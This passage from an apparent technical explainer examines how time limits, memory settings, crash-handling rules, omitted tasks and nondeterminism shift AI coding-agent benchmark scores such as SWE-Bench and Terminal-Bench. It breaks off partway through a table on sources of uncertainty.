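The researchers then raised the limits to as much as 32 times the original, but only for some of the systems because of the cost. Agents could still stop as soon as they finished. At the longest limit, few timed out apart from the small Qwen 3.5 models.

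The extra time nearly eliminated some large differences between agent harnesses. Under the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, Terminal-Bench's own agent, with the same reasoning-effort setting. The longer limits closed this gap and reduced a 30-point gap for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini to five points.

Buchanan and colleagues conclude that Codex's advantage was mostly speed, not an ability to solve more tasks. The comparison doesn't show how much of Terminus-2's extra time went to waiting for replies, running commands or taking more turns.

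Differences between models remained even with more time. GLM 5.1 solved many tasks at much shorter limits than the other models in the sweep. GPT-5.4 also eventually solved a large share, but used more tokens. Three smaller open-weight models, Qwen 3.5 9B, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, improved with more time before leveling off at a lower share. At that point, something other than the time limit caused most of their remaining failures.

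A second study, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, ran 13 commercial models on Terminal-Bench 2 with the official time and memory limits and again without them, five times each. Removing both limits raised pass rates by roughly 5 to 10 points, but some of that gain may come from the extra memory.

That difference affects comparisons of published scores. According to the study, model developers reported Terminal-Bench 2 scores with the official limits in place, except for the Qwen models, whose scores came from runs without them. Comparing the published scores directly therefore favors Qwen. The study includes no Qwen runs with the limits on, so it doesn't show by how much.

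### Timeouts that more time might not fix

A high share of timeouts doesn't mean that the agents were close to succeeding. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long tasks, such as repairing a robot's mapping software or reproducing a published experiment, with a limit of 90 minutes per task. Each task is scored from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and counts as solved at 0.95 or above. The best model, Grok 4.5, solved 28.3% of the tasks, and the average across models was 6.4%.

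In 518 of the 660 unsuccessful runs (79%), the agent was still working when the 90 minutes ran out. Most of these runs were far from finished, with average credit between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. Some would probably have succeeded with another hour, while in others the agent was repeating steps without making progress or had misunderstood the task. Only a rerun with a longer limit could show how many belong to each group.

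In another 124 runs, the agent stopped on its own before the deadline without having solved the task, so a longer limit wouldn't have helped. In 14 of these runs, the agent had already scored at least 0.75 and stopped because it wrongly believed it had finished.

The 90-minute limit also influenced the choice of tasks. Li and colleagues repeatedly ran DeepSeek V4 Pro for up to 90 minutes and adjusted the tasks until they were difficult but solvable. The limit is therefore part of what makes the tasks hard, and the scores depend on it.

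### What happens to unfinished work

When time runs out, the evaluation harness can grade whatever the agent has produced or count the run as a failure. This choice can change a score as much as the length of the limit does.

For SWE-Bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues set a budget of 50 minutes, or 3,000 seconds. The harness stops the agent after 2,940 seconds and grades the patch as it stands. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit on 78 of the 642 tasks, and 65 of those patches passed.

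Gemini solved 609 tasks, for an overall score of 94.9%. If every timeout had counted as a failure, it would have been credited with 544 tasks and scored 84.7%. The rule for unfinished work therefore added about 10 points to Gemini's score, with no change to the model, time limit or patches. Other systems would also lose points under the stricter rule if any of their timed-out runs had passed.

Terminal-Bench's harness also grades unfinished work, but Buchanan and colleagues found that only 11.8% of timed-out attempts passed. One reason for the difference from SWE-Bench Pro V2 is that Gemini could solve nearly all of that benchmark's tasks anyway. The kind of task probably matters too. An agent that writes a correct patch in 20 minutes and spends the next 30 testing it can still pass if time runs out during the testing. If a program is still compiling at the deadline, the tests usually have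 nothing to run.

*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) takes the stricter approach. It gives agents 4, 10 or 20 minutes to train models that make predictions from tables of data. If an agent exceeds the limit by more than a small margin, the harness records a timeout even if a submission file exists.

However, these timeouts don't lower the benchmark's main performance score, because Pinchuk uses the median of the first five successful runs and reports the success rate separately. A model that makes excellent predictions but often finishes late can therefore rank high on performance and low on reliability. SWE-Bench Pro V2 combines the two in a single pass rate.

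*CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also requires agents to finish on time. In each of its 300 tasks, the agent must write a checker, a program that scans source code for a particular kind of bug without running it. The agent has 50 minutes, and a checker can pass only if the agent ends its work normally. Timeouts were the largest category in a sample of 4,360 failed runs, at 25.3%.

| Benchmark | Time limit | Unfinished work at the deadline |
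|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 50 minutes | The harness grades the patch |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Different for each task | The harness grades the state of the container |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | 90 minutes | The harness gives partial credit |
| TML-bench | 4, 10 or 20 minutes | The run counts as a timeout |
| CheckerBench | 50 minutes | The run counts as a failure |

Grading unfinished work gives credit to an agent that has solved the task and is only double-checking its solution. It also makes scores depend partly on luck, because time can run out halfway through an edit, when a file that worked earlier is temporarily broken. An agent that keeps a working version at all times has an advantage.

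The stricter rule tests whether the agent can recognize that it has finished. This matters for agents that will work unattended, because the next step in an automated process may not start until the agent stops. But under this rule, a correct patch with no final message scores zero, the same as an empty patch. Evaluators can avoid choosing between the two rules by grading the unfinished work and reporting how many passes came from timed-out runs, as Dan and colleagues did for Gemini.

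### Slow replies and parallel runs

A time limit includes the time an agent spends waiting for its model. If an agent takes n turns, and each turn needs r seconds for the model's reply and c seconds for the command, then

time used = n × (r + c).

An agent that needs 100 turns, each with a 15-second reply and a 10-second command, takes 2,500 seconds, which is within the 2,940 seconds that SWE-Bench Pro V2 allows. If the model's servers are busy and each reply takes 25 seconds, the same work needs 3,500 seconds, and the harness stops the agent after 84 turns. The agent's score may then be lower even though its decisions were no worse.

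A larger model, or one that reasons at length, usually takes longer to reply. Reply time also depends on the provider's hardware and on how many other customers are using it, and both can change from one day to the next.

Models can take very different numbers of turns in similar amounts of time. On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, using the same agent harness, MiniMax M3 took an average of 314 turns in 90 minutes, while GLM 5.1 took 120 turns in 93 minutes. MiniMax therefore had more than twice as many opportunities to run a test or correct a mistake. Each turn took about 17 seconds for MiniMax and 46 for GLM, including the time to run commands.

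For open-weight models, the evaluator also chooses who runs the model. Buchanan and colleagues name four models whose results in Terminus-2 were dominated by timeouts: Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 4 31B, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 mini. They accessed the first three through the hosting company Together AI. Slow service may have contributed to the timeouts, but weaker models may also need more turns. Still, another team could run the same model on faster servers and get a higher score under the same limit.

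Running many tasks in parallel can slow agents down. Containers on one machine may compete for its processors, so builds and tests take longer. The agents may also exceed the model provider's rate limit, so some have to wait and try again. The task clock normally keeps running during these delays.

When Dan and colleagues compared three agent harnesses, they repeated an attempt once if it ran out of time or crashed without passing. They ran the repeat with fewer tasks in parallel and counted the second result. They applied this rule to every combination of model and harness.

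The rule reduces the effect of a crowded machine, but it also gives agents a second chance after some failures. An agent that spends 50 minutes on a bad approach gets to start again, while one that submits a wrong patch after ten minutes doesn't. Systems that often reach the limit therefore benefit most, and their scores may be slightly higher than they would be with only one attempt.

### Limits on steps, tokens and money

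Evaluators can also limit a run's turns, tokens or cost. These limits don't depend on server speed, but each favors a different kind of agent. The table shows averages per task for five of the models on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, with the share of tasks each one solved.

| Model | Turns | Tokens (millions) | Minutes | Cost | Solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 197 | 8.9 | 75 | $10.95 | 28.3 |
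| GPT-5.5 | 208 | 4.2 | 73 | $21.00 | 15.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 314 | 20.2 | 90 | $6.13 | 6.5 |
| GLM 5.1 | 120 | 5.8 | 93 | $5.46 | 4.3 |
| Hy3 | 435 | 25.3 | 176 | $3.62 | 2.2 |

A cap of five million tokens would stop Hy3's average run after about a fifth of its tokens but would not affect GPT-5.5's. A $5 cap would do the reverse, stopping GPT-5.5's average run after about a quarter of its spending without affecting Hy3's.

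Hy3's average of 176 minutes is almost twice the official limit. Either its limit was longer than the other models' or the recorded time includes something other than the agent's work. In both cases, its results are harder to compare with the rest.

A limit on turns is easy to enforce, and the server's speed doesn't affect how much an agent can do within it. But a turn can contain a single short command or a script that does the work of ten commands. The agent harness also affects how many turns the same job takes. For example, a turn limit would penalize mini-SWE-agent because its short command timeout makes agents check on a slow test suite repeatedly.

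Tokens are a better measure of how much text the model processes, but evaluators have to decide which tokens to count. The totals in the table include the model's input, so they recount much of the conversation on every turn. Counting only output tokens avoids this, and Buchanan and colleagues used that count as a second scale alongside time. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same number of tokens can represent different amounts of text.

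A spending limit most closely matches a customer's budget. It also puts expensive and cheap models on a common scale, which a token limit doesn't. But prices change, and providers often charge less for input they have recently processed. Li and colleagues used list prices from June 2026 and charged all input at the full rate because not every provider guarantees the discount. Actual bills could be much lower, so a model might reach a $5 cap under one accounting method and stay well below it under another.

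Limits on turns, tokens and model fees can't stop a command that hangs, because a hanging command uses none of them. Evaluators therefore need a time limit even if they rely mainly on another cap. A time limit, however, can work without the other caps. Dan and colleagues set no limit on steps or cost in mini-SWE-agent and relied on the 50-minute time limit. The average model bill was only about $2 to $3 per task for the systems whose costs they report.

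Their results also suggest that a moderate cap on any of these quantities would mostly stop runs that were going to fail. In their harness comparison, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many output tokens as the median successful run with the same model and harness. Agents that failed had usually kept trying rather than giving up early.

### A tight limit or eight hours

Pinchuk defends short time limits, arguing that producing a decent result quickly and improving a result over time are different abilities. The first matters to a programmer waiting for an answer, and the second to someone who leaves an agent working overnight. A benchmark with several time limits can measure both.

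On average, the ten models on TML-bench made better predictions with more time, but individual models didn't improve consistently. Pinchuk compared each model's median result at 4, 10 and 20 minutes in four competitions. The median improved or stayed the same with each increase in the limit in only 23 of the 40 combinations of model and competition. Each median came from five runs, so some of the declines are probably due to chance. The prompts also differed, with the 20-minute version directing agents toward XGBoost, a popular method for predictions from tables, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of time alone.

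Li and colleagues likewise accept that their rankings partly reflect how efficiently agents use their time. They expect an agent could gain more by avoiding repeated checks and pointless exploration than by reasoning better at each step. Efficiency is reasonable to measure on long tasks, provided readers don't take the score as a measure of what the model can do without a deadline.

The main problem with a tight limit is that the number chosen can decide which agent looks best. Buchanan and colleagues call a fixed budget "an arbitrary operating point". They recommend setting a minimum based on the task and testing how much scores change with other limits. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, the minimum was 1.5 times what the reference solution and grading tests needed, and the maintainers raised the time limits of four tasks.

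This minimum ensures that a task is possible, but not that an agent has a fair amount of time. A reference solution is a script of known commands, so its running time doesn't include reading the instruction, waiting for a model or trying approaches that fail. If the script takes two minutes, a three-minute limit satisfies the rule, but few agents would finish.

Terminal-Bench removed most of the time pressure in version 4.0 by giving every task an eight-hour limit. The maintainers first ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they expected agents to need, then looked for lower settings that didn't change the results. Frontier models now rarely or never reach the time limit, and version 4.0 has fewer timeouts and errors than version 3.0. Because agents work differently with more time, the maintainers require new runs for version 4.0 instead of carrying over old scores.

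Now that few errors come from time limits, many of the remaining ones come from models that refuse a task or exceed the maximum reply length. Claude Sonnet 5 had trouble with both time and length, so its score still depends partly on these limits. It used 21.6 billion tokens for its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and sometimes still ran out of time. The maintainers hadn't switched on a setting that allows replies of up to 128,000 tokens, which might have helped.

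An eight-hour limit can also be expensive. If all 66 tasks ran to the limit, a single pass through the benchmark would take 528 hours of container time. The first version had 80 tasks, mostly with five-minute limits, and would have needed about seven hours at five minutes per task. In practice, most agents finish early, but one that gets stuck can keep a container running, and costing money, for up to eight hours.

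With a long limit, a pass rate alone also hides differences in speed. If one agent solves a task in ten minutes and another in seven hours, both get full credit, even though the first is clearly better for most uses.

Evaluators can recover this information by recording when each agent finishes. He and colleagues did this with their 50-minute runs on CheckerBench. They recalculated the average pass rate of their 21 systems as if the runs had ended earlier, counting only checkers that were complete by then:

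| Cutoff | Average pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 7.2 |
| 30 minutes | 26.1 |
| 50 minutes | 32.3 |

The last ten minutes added only 2.3 points to the average, so a somewhat longer limit would probably have added little more. Qwen3.8-Max and HY4-Preview gained the most in those ten minutes, so a 40-minute limit would have lowered their scores the most.

Recalculated scores aren't quite the same as scores from a real ten-minute limit, because an agent that knows it has ten minutes may skip some tests and submit its first working version. He et al. didn't test this. If agents don't know the limit, the two scores should be close, as long as the harness treats unfinished work the same way in both cases.

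A long time limit with recorded finishing times is therefore more informative than a short one. From a 40-minute run of the two agents in the earlier example, a reader could work out that they score 46% and 26% at five minutes and 80% and 76% at 40 minutes. A five-minute run would give only the five-minute scores.

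## Memory limits, crashed runs and missing tasks

An agent's container can run out of memory well before the time limit. The operating system may then kill the command that used too much, and sometimes this ends the whole run. In one experiment, Anthropic raised a Claude model's pass rate on Terminal-Bench by 6 points just by removing the memory and processor limits. Evaluators also have to decide how to count runs that crash and tasks that don't work on their machines. These decisions can change a score by several points even when the agent's work is the same.

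### Guaranteed allocation and kill threshold

A container has two memory settings. The guaranteed allocation is the amount the machine reserves for it, and the kill threshold is the amount above which the operating system may start killing its processes. In Kubernetes, a common system for running containers on groups of machines, these are called the "request" and the "limit". Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers* explains that a container can use more than its request if the machine has memory to spare. If an operator sets only a limit, Kubernetes normally uses the same number for the request.

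A container that reaches its processor limit slows down but keeps running, so a shortage of processing power tends to cause timeouts rather than crashes.

Equal memory settings cause trouble because coding agents use memory in short bursts. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded Claude Code's memory use once a second in 144 runs on tasks from SWE-rebench, another collection of GitHub issues. They set no limit on the containers. Early in a run, before the heavy commands, memory use averaged about 185 MB. Test suites and package installations pushed it to between 500 MB and 2 GB, typically for a second or two. The most extreme case, a task from a medical imaging library, averaged 264 MB and peaked at 4,060 MB.

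If that container had a limit of 2,048 MB, the agent would use 13% of it on average, but the operating system could still kill its test command when memory use peaked. Reserving enough memory for the peak would prevent this, but more than 90% of that memory would be idle most of the time, and a machine with 128 GB could hold only about 32 containers.

Separating the two settings lets more containers fit on a machine. With 512 MB reserved for each container and a kill threshold of 4 GB, the same machine could hold 256 containers, as long as few of them reach peak memory use at the same time. If too many do, the machine runs short of memory and Kubernetes is likely to remove containers that have exceeded their reservations, so whether a run survives depends partly on how much memory other containers are using.

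Harbor lets evaluators choose how to apply the memory and processor figures in a task's configuration file. Harbor's *Managing Resources* lists five policies:

| Policy | Reserves the stated amount | Enforces it as a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| `request` | Yes | No |
| `limit` | No | Yes |
| `guarantee` | Yes | Yes |
| `auto` | Depends on the container provider | Depends on the container provider |
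| `ignore` | No | No |

The file contains a single number for memory, so two teams can run the same task with "4,096 MB" and enforce different rules.

### Anthropic's experiment with six settings

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, began with a mismatch between Anthropic's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores and the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were also failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's Kubernetes cluster treated each task's recommended resources as both the reservation and the ceiling, while the provider behind the official leaderboard let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

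Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended resources to no cap. It used the same Claude model, agent harness and tasks each time. The table shows both ends of the range and the point where the pattern changed.

| Ceiling | Infrastructure errors | Pass rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 times the specification | 5.8% | – |
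| 3 times the specification | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Raising resources to as much as three times the specification mainly prevented crashes. The drop in errors was highly statistically significant, but the change in pass rate was not (p = 0.40). Anthropic found that most runs that crashed under strict enforcement would have failed anyway, because the agent had hit the memory limit while exploring an approach that wasn't leading to a solution.

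Beyond that point, the extra resources helped agents solve more tasks. Infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points, while the pass rate rose by almost 4. Even if every run saved from a crash had passed, that would explain only 1.6 points of the increase. The rest must have come from runs that would not have had infrastructure errors under the tighter ceiling.

Anthropic's explanation is that generous limits let agents install large packages, start resource-intensive subprocesses and run test suites that need a lot of memory. A tight limit can also cause an agent to fail without ending the run. According to Kubernetes, the operating system typically stops one process in the container that tried to allocate too much memory. An agent could therefore lose a compiler or test command, carry on without its result and submit a wrong answer, which would look like an ordinary failure.

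The total gain of 6 points was statistically significant (p < 0.01). Anthropic found an effect in the same direction with its other models, though the size varied. It did not rigorously test other companies' models, so the experiment can't show how much a change in resources would alter the ranking of models such as Claude and GPT.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and raised memory to as much as five times the baseline. The pass rate rose with each increase, but the total gain was 1.54 percentage points, or about 35 more successes in 2,270 attempts. Most SWE-bench tasks are small repairs in Python projects, and they need less memory than compiling a large program or training a model.

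### How a memory limit favors one strategy

In the Terminal-Bench task `bn-fit-modify`, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables influence each other. Some language models start by installing common Python data analysis packages such as pandas, networkx and scikit-learn. This works with generous memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during installation, before the agent has written any solution code.

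Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which takes less memory and can succeed under either limit. Two models equally able to fit the network could therefore get different scores because one tries a large package first.

Both strategies are reasonable. A programmer with a normal workstation would probably install the packages, while one using a small device might have to avoid them. A tight limit is a fair test of whether the agent can work with little memory, provided the agent knows about the limit. If it doesn't, the score partly reflects whether the agent's usual approach happens to fit within the container's memory.

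### Setting a floor and a ceiling

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both a guaranteed allocation and a higher kill threshold for each task, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a kill threshold of three times the specification met this condition and removed almost two-thirds of the infrastructure errors. Buchanan and colleagues note that Anthropic used this arrangement for the Terminal-Bench score it announced with Claude Opus 4.6.

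"Within noise" is a weak test in a small experiment, because a few runs can fail to reveal a real difference of several points. A stricter test would require the data to rule out any difference above a chosen margin, as Lin and colleagues did when they compared agents with and without test execution. The right ceiling could also change when a new model tends to use heavier tools.

Buchanan and colleagues used a simpler method for the repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1. They set the same minimum for time, memory and processing power, which was 1.5 times what the reference solution and grading tests needed. They changed the memory allowance of seven tasks and the processor allowance of two.

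Three of the repaired tasks changed only in their resources. With a new memory allowance, the average pass rate rose from 15.0% to 18.3% on `gpt2-codegolf` and from 8.3% to 10.0% on `torch-pipeline-parallelism`. It rose from 75.0% to 86.7% on `crack-7z-hash`, where the time limit also changed. The small gains on the first two tasks suggest that memory wasn't the main obstacle there for most agents.

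The 1.5-times rule is easy to apply because it needs only the reference solution, while Anthropic's method needs many agent runs at several settings. But the rule guarantees enough memory only for the reference solution's approach. If a reference solution to the Bayesian-network task used only the standard library and peaked at 400 MB, a limit of 600 MB would satisfy the rule and still stop an agent that installed the usual packages.

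In its announcement of version 2.1, Terminal-Bench (2026) defined the problem more broadly. It counted eight tasks in version 2.0 whose resources were too small for at least one valid approach, from either the reference solution or a frontier model, to finish reliably. For version 4.0, the maintainers adopted Anthropic's method for the whole benchmark. Snorkel AI explains that agents had been failing some tasks in version 3.0 because of the tasks' resource budgets, even though the agents could do the work.

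Limiting the number of processor cores a container can see is sometimes a better fix for memory failures than adding memory. Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, fixed a Terminal-Bench task called `caffe-cifar-10` this way. Build programs often start one job per visible core, and each job needs its own memory, so a build command that works on a laptop can run out of memory on a large server.

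### Three ways to count a crashed run

Some runs will crash even with sensible limits. The model provider may have an outage, a login may expire or a container may fail to start. Evaluators can count such a run as a failure, repeat it or leave it out of the score.

Suppose an agent attempts 500 tasks and 30 of its runs crash. It solves 376 of the other 470. The score then depends on the rule:

| Treatment of the 30 crashes | Calculation | Pass rate |
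|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 376 / 500 | 75.2% |
| Leave them out | 376 / 470 | 80.0% |
| Repeat them, and the agent solves 24 | 400 / 500 | 80.0% |
| Repeat them, and the agent solves 6 | 382 / 500 | 76.4% |

Leaving out crashed runs gives the same result as repeating them only if the agent does as well on the crashed tasks as on the rest. This is doubtful when memory limits cause the crashes. Anthropic found that most of the crashed runs in its experiment would have failed anyway, so leaving them out would have made the model look better than it was.

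How a benchmark treats a crashed run should depend on what caused the crash. An outage at the model provider isn't evidence about the agent, so repeating the run is fairest. An agent that exceeds a published memory limit by installing too much has failed under the benchmark's rules. Excluding that run would hide the failure, and repeating it would give the agent another chance to choose an approach that uses less memory. Counting such a run as a failure is fair only if the limit is high enough that ordinary commands don't exceed it by accident.

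Buchanan and colleagues excluded infrastructure failures, about 27% of the original runs, from their analysis of timeouts. That was reasonable for studying why agents fail, but a benchmark score with that many missing runs would be hard to interpret. If an agent passed 60% of the remaining 73%, its pass rate on all the runs could be anywhere from 44% to 71%, depending on how the missing runs would have turned out.

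The harness study by Dan and colleagues and the one by Liu and Han used different rules:

| Event | Dan and colleagues | Liu and Han |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure ends the run | Repeat once if it hasn't passed, and count the second result | Leave the run out |
| The agent reaches the time limit | Grade its work, and repeat once if it doesn't pass | Grade its work and count the result |
| The grader fails to finish | Count 13 known crashes as failures | Leave the run out |

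Dan and colleagues keep all 642 tasks in every score, which makes the scores easy to compare. But the grader crashed 13 times because two agent harnesses came with a different version of Node, and the crashes weren't evenly distributed. Kimi K3 had five in Pi, two in OpenCode and none in mini-SWE-agent. It solved 11 more tasks in OpenCode than in Pi, a difference of 1.7 points. The difference would have been eight tasks (1.2 points) if all seven crashed runs had been correct, or six tasks (0.9 points) if only the five in Pi had been. Up to 0.8 points of the gap could thus come from how the grader handled a software conflict.

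Liu and Han avoid counting faults outside an agent's control against it, but their systems are sometimes scored on slightly different sets of tasks. In one evaluation on their 45 hardest tasks, Qwen3.8-27B in Claude Code solved 19 of the 43 that could be scored, or 44.2%. Counting the two lost runs as failures would give 42.2%, and counting them as passes would give 46.7%. To compare two harnesses, Liu and Han use only tasks scored in both, so a lost run in one harness doesn't give the other an advantage.

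Their rule also depends on which problems they attribute to the infrastructure and which to the agent harness. On the larger set of 447 tasks, 34 of Qwen3.8-27B's runs in OpenCode stopped because a reply exceeded the maximum length, and all but one of them failed. Liu and Han count these runs because they expect a harness to handle cut-off replies. The pass rate is 70.1% with these runs included, and excluding them as technical faults would have raised it to 75.7%.

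Except in unusual cases, Epoch AI resolves errors before it reports scores on its benchmarking website. But when it used multiple-choice science questions to compare companies that host open-weight models, it retried each failed request up to three times and counted it as a wrong answer if it still failed. This substantially lowered the scores of hosts that often rejected requests for exceeding their rate limits. Counting failed requests as wrong answers makes sense in a test of hosting services, but it would be misleading in a comparison of models.

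### Tasks left out from the start

Evaluators sometimes leave out tasks that don't run reliably on their machines. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. OpenAI also used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI itself uses 484. The other 16 don't run reliably on its system, typically because their tests need the internet or the old project code conflicts with the specified packages.

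The choice of denominator can change a score noticeably. If an agent solves 375 tasks and all of them are among Epoch AI's 484, its pass rate is

375 / 484 = 77.5%.

If the evaluator counts the missing 16 as failures, it is

375 / 500 = 75.0%.

The 2.5-point difference is the pass rate on the included tasks multiplied by the share of tasks left out, or 77.5% × 16/500. Leaving out the same number of tasks therefore makes a larger difference for stronger agents. Solving 375 tasks would give a score of 78.6% if 477 tasks were included and 76.7% if 489 were.

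These figures assume that the agent would solve none of the missing tasks. If it could solve 12 of the 16, the same proportion as elsewhere, leaving them out would have no effect. Suppose it solved 375 of all 500 tasks when every task worked. Its score on the 484 would then depend on how many of those 375 were among the missing 16:

| Missing tasks the agent can solve | Solved among the 484 | Pass rate on the 484 |
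|---|---|---|
| 0 | 375 | 77.5% |
| 12 | 363 | 75.0% |
| 16 | 359 | 74.2% |

Epoch AI expects omitting 16 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks to have little effect on scores in practice. On the SWE-bench maintainers' leaderboard, GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% on all 500 tasks and would have scored 59.8% without the 16. At least one leaderboard run had solved 11 of the 16, so most were solvable. The largest possible effect is 3.2 points, for a model that solves every included task and none of the omitted ones.

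A fixed list also means every model is scored on the same tasks, whereas crashes remove different tasks from each system's score. But evaluators should settle the list before seeing any results. Otherwise, they could drop tasks that their preferred model failed and call those tasks unreliable.

If a run has to stop early, a random task order prevents a similar bias. Liu and Han put the 447 tasks for Claude Opus 5.5 in random order beforehand. All three harnesses completed 391 of them. Claude Code, which completed the full set, passed 95.1% of those 391 tasks and 94.4% of all 447 (422 tasks). If the harnesses had worked through the tasks project by project, the unfinished tasks could all have come from the hardest project, and the difference between the two pass rates might have been much larger.

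Repairing a broken task avoids the question of whether to count it in the denominator. Anthropic later fixed the tasks it had left out and reported scores on all 500. Z.ai also repaired Terminal-Bench 2.0 environments, where Claude Code crashed because some container images lacked a standard package called procps. Buchanan and colleagues report that Z.ai's environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. The fixes adapted the containers to Claude Code in particular, so the higher score doesn't show how much other agent harnesses would have gained.

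## How much scores vary between identical runs

A rerun usually gives a different score, even when the containers, time limits and rules for crashed runs stay the same. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their systems ten times on SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the system, the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, which is more than many published improvements. The choice of tasks adds uncertainty that rerunning the same tasks doesn't measure.

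### Why a rerun gives a different result

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that runs the model normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so in theory the same prompt should always produce the same reply.

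Identical requests to a model often get different replies, partly because computers round numbers as they add them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the result can therefore depend on the order of the additions. If a computer kept only three digits, for example, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 would give 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) would give 101. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a small rounding difference can change which one ranks higher. The lab concludes that changing server load is the main reason identical requests get different replies (quoted in Willison, 2025).

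Evaluators who run a model themselves can remove the effect of batch size on its outputs. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that does this but makes the model about 34% slower on average. Users of a hosted model have less control because the provider can change the software, load and routing behind a model name at any time, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) point out in *Identical Runs, Different Results*.

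The container is another source of variation. A test runner may print how many seconds the tests took, so the model's input differs slightly from one run to the next. On a busy machine, a command that normally finishes in 28 seconds may hit a 30-second timeout.

These small differences matter because everything the model has written or read becomes input for its next step. Bjarnason and colleagues looked for the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. With the coding model DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference came at token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at temperature zero, both within the first 1% of a run.

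In one Django task, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. One run then continued with a plan to search for the `Paginator` class, and the other with a plan to check the Django source code. The first searched a single file and later inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the file's syntax. The second searched a whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more for this reason, but they didn't test that.

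### Ten runs of each system

The experiment tested three open-weight models in two agent harnesses, the minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, at each model's recommended temperature and at zero. Each of the 12 set-ups ran ten times on 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The table shows the average pass rate, the standard deviation between runs in brackets, and the gap between the best and worst runs in percentage points.

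| Model and temperature | nano-agent (%) | Gap | R2E-Gym (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 0.6 | 16.4 (0.7) | 2.2 | 23.9 (1.4) | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, 0 | 16.4 (1.2) | 3.6 | 22.3 (1.8) | 5.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview, 1.0 | 31.4 (1.0) | 3.6 | 34.4 (1.5) | 5.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview, 0 | 20.4 (1.0) | 3.2 | 19.2 (1.5) | 4.6 |
| Devstral-2, 0.2 | 63.5 (1.1) | 3.2 | 34.9 (1.5) | 4.8 |
| Devstral-2, 0 | 63.8 (1.6) | 6.0 | 35.4 (1.7) | 5.8 |

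Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the scores more stable. The standard deviation was never lower than at the recommended temperature and was sometimes higher, although ten runs are too few to show that any of the increases is real. At temperature zero, the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points in three of the six set-ups.

Setting the temperature to zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points in one harness and 15 in the other. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because it changes the behavior that the evaluator wants to measure.

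Stronger models' scores can vary less between runs. Liu and Han ran Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code three times on their 45 hardest tasks, and it solved 36, 37 and 36. But the total can stay stable even when many task results change, because gains and losses cancel out. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) had a different result when the same model repeated them at temperature zero.

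Scores vary between identical runs because a system solves some tasks only some of the time. In *AgentLens* (2026), an agent tried 32 test cases five times each. It passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16.

### The error in a single pass rate

If a system solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of its pass rate is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the rate the system would get on a very large pool of similar tasks. About 95% of measurements fall within 1.96 standard errors of the rate on the large pool. For a pass rate of 70% on 500 tasks, the standard error is 2.0 points, which gives a margin of about 4 points either way. On the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, the same pass rate would have a margin of 11 points.

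The standard error formula treats tasks as independent, but several tasks may come from one repository and be hard for the same reason. Miller recommends correcting for such groups. The correction tripled the standard error on a reading benchmark with several questions per passage.

The formula also combines two kinds of uncertainty. Let q be a system's chance of solving one particular task, averaged over many reruns. Then

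p(1 − p) = variance of q between tasks + average of q(1 − q).

The first term reflects the choice of tasks, and the second reflects the variation between runs. If a system always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, every rerun gives exactly 50%, and all the uncertainty is in the first term. If it instead has a 50% chance of solving each task, all the uncertainty is in the second term.

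Most benchmarks are somewhere in between. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent tried 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, so all the variation came from the other 35. Its overall pass rate was 19.5%, and variation between runs made up about a third of the total variance. For one attempt at each of the 128 tasks, this works out as follows:

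| Source of uncertainty | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|
| Variation between runs | 2.0 |
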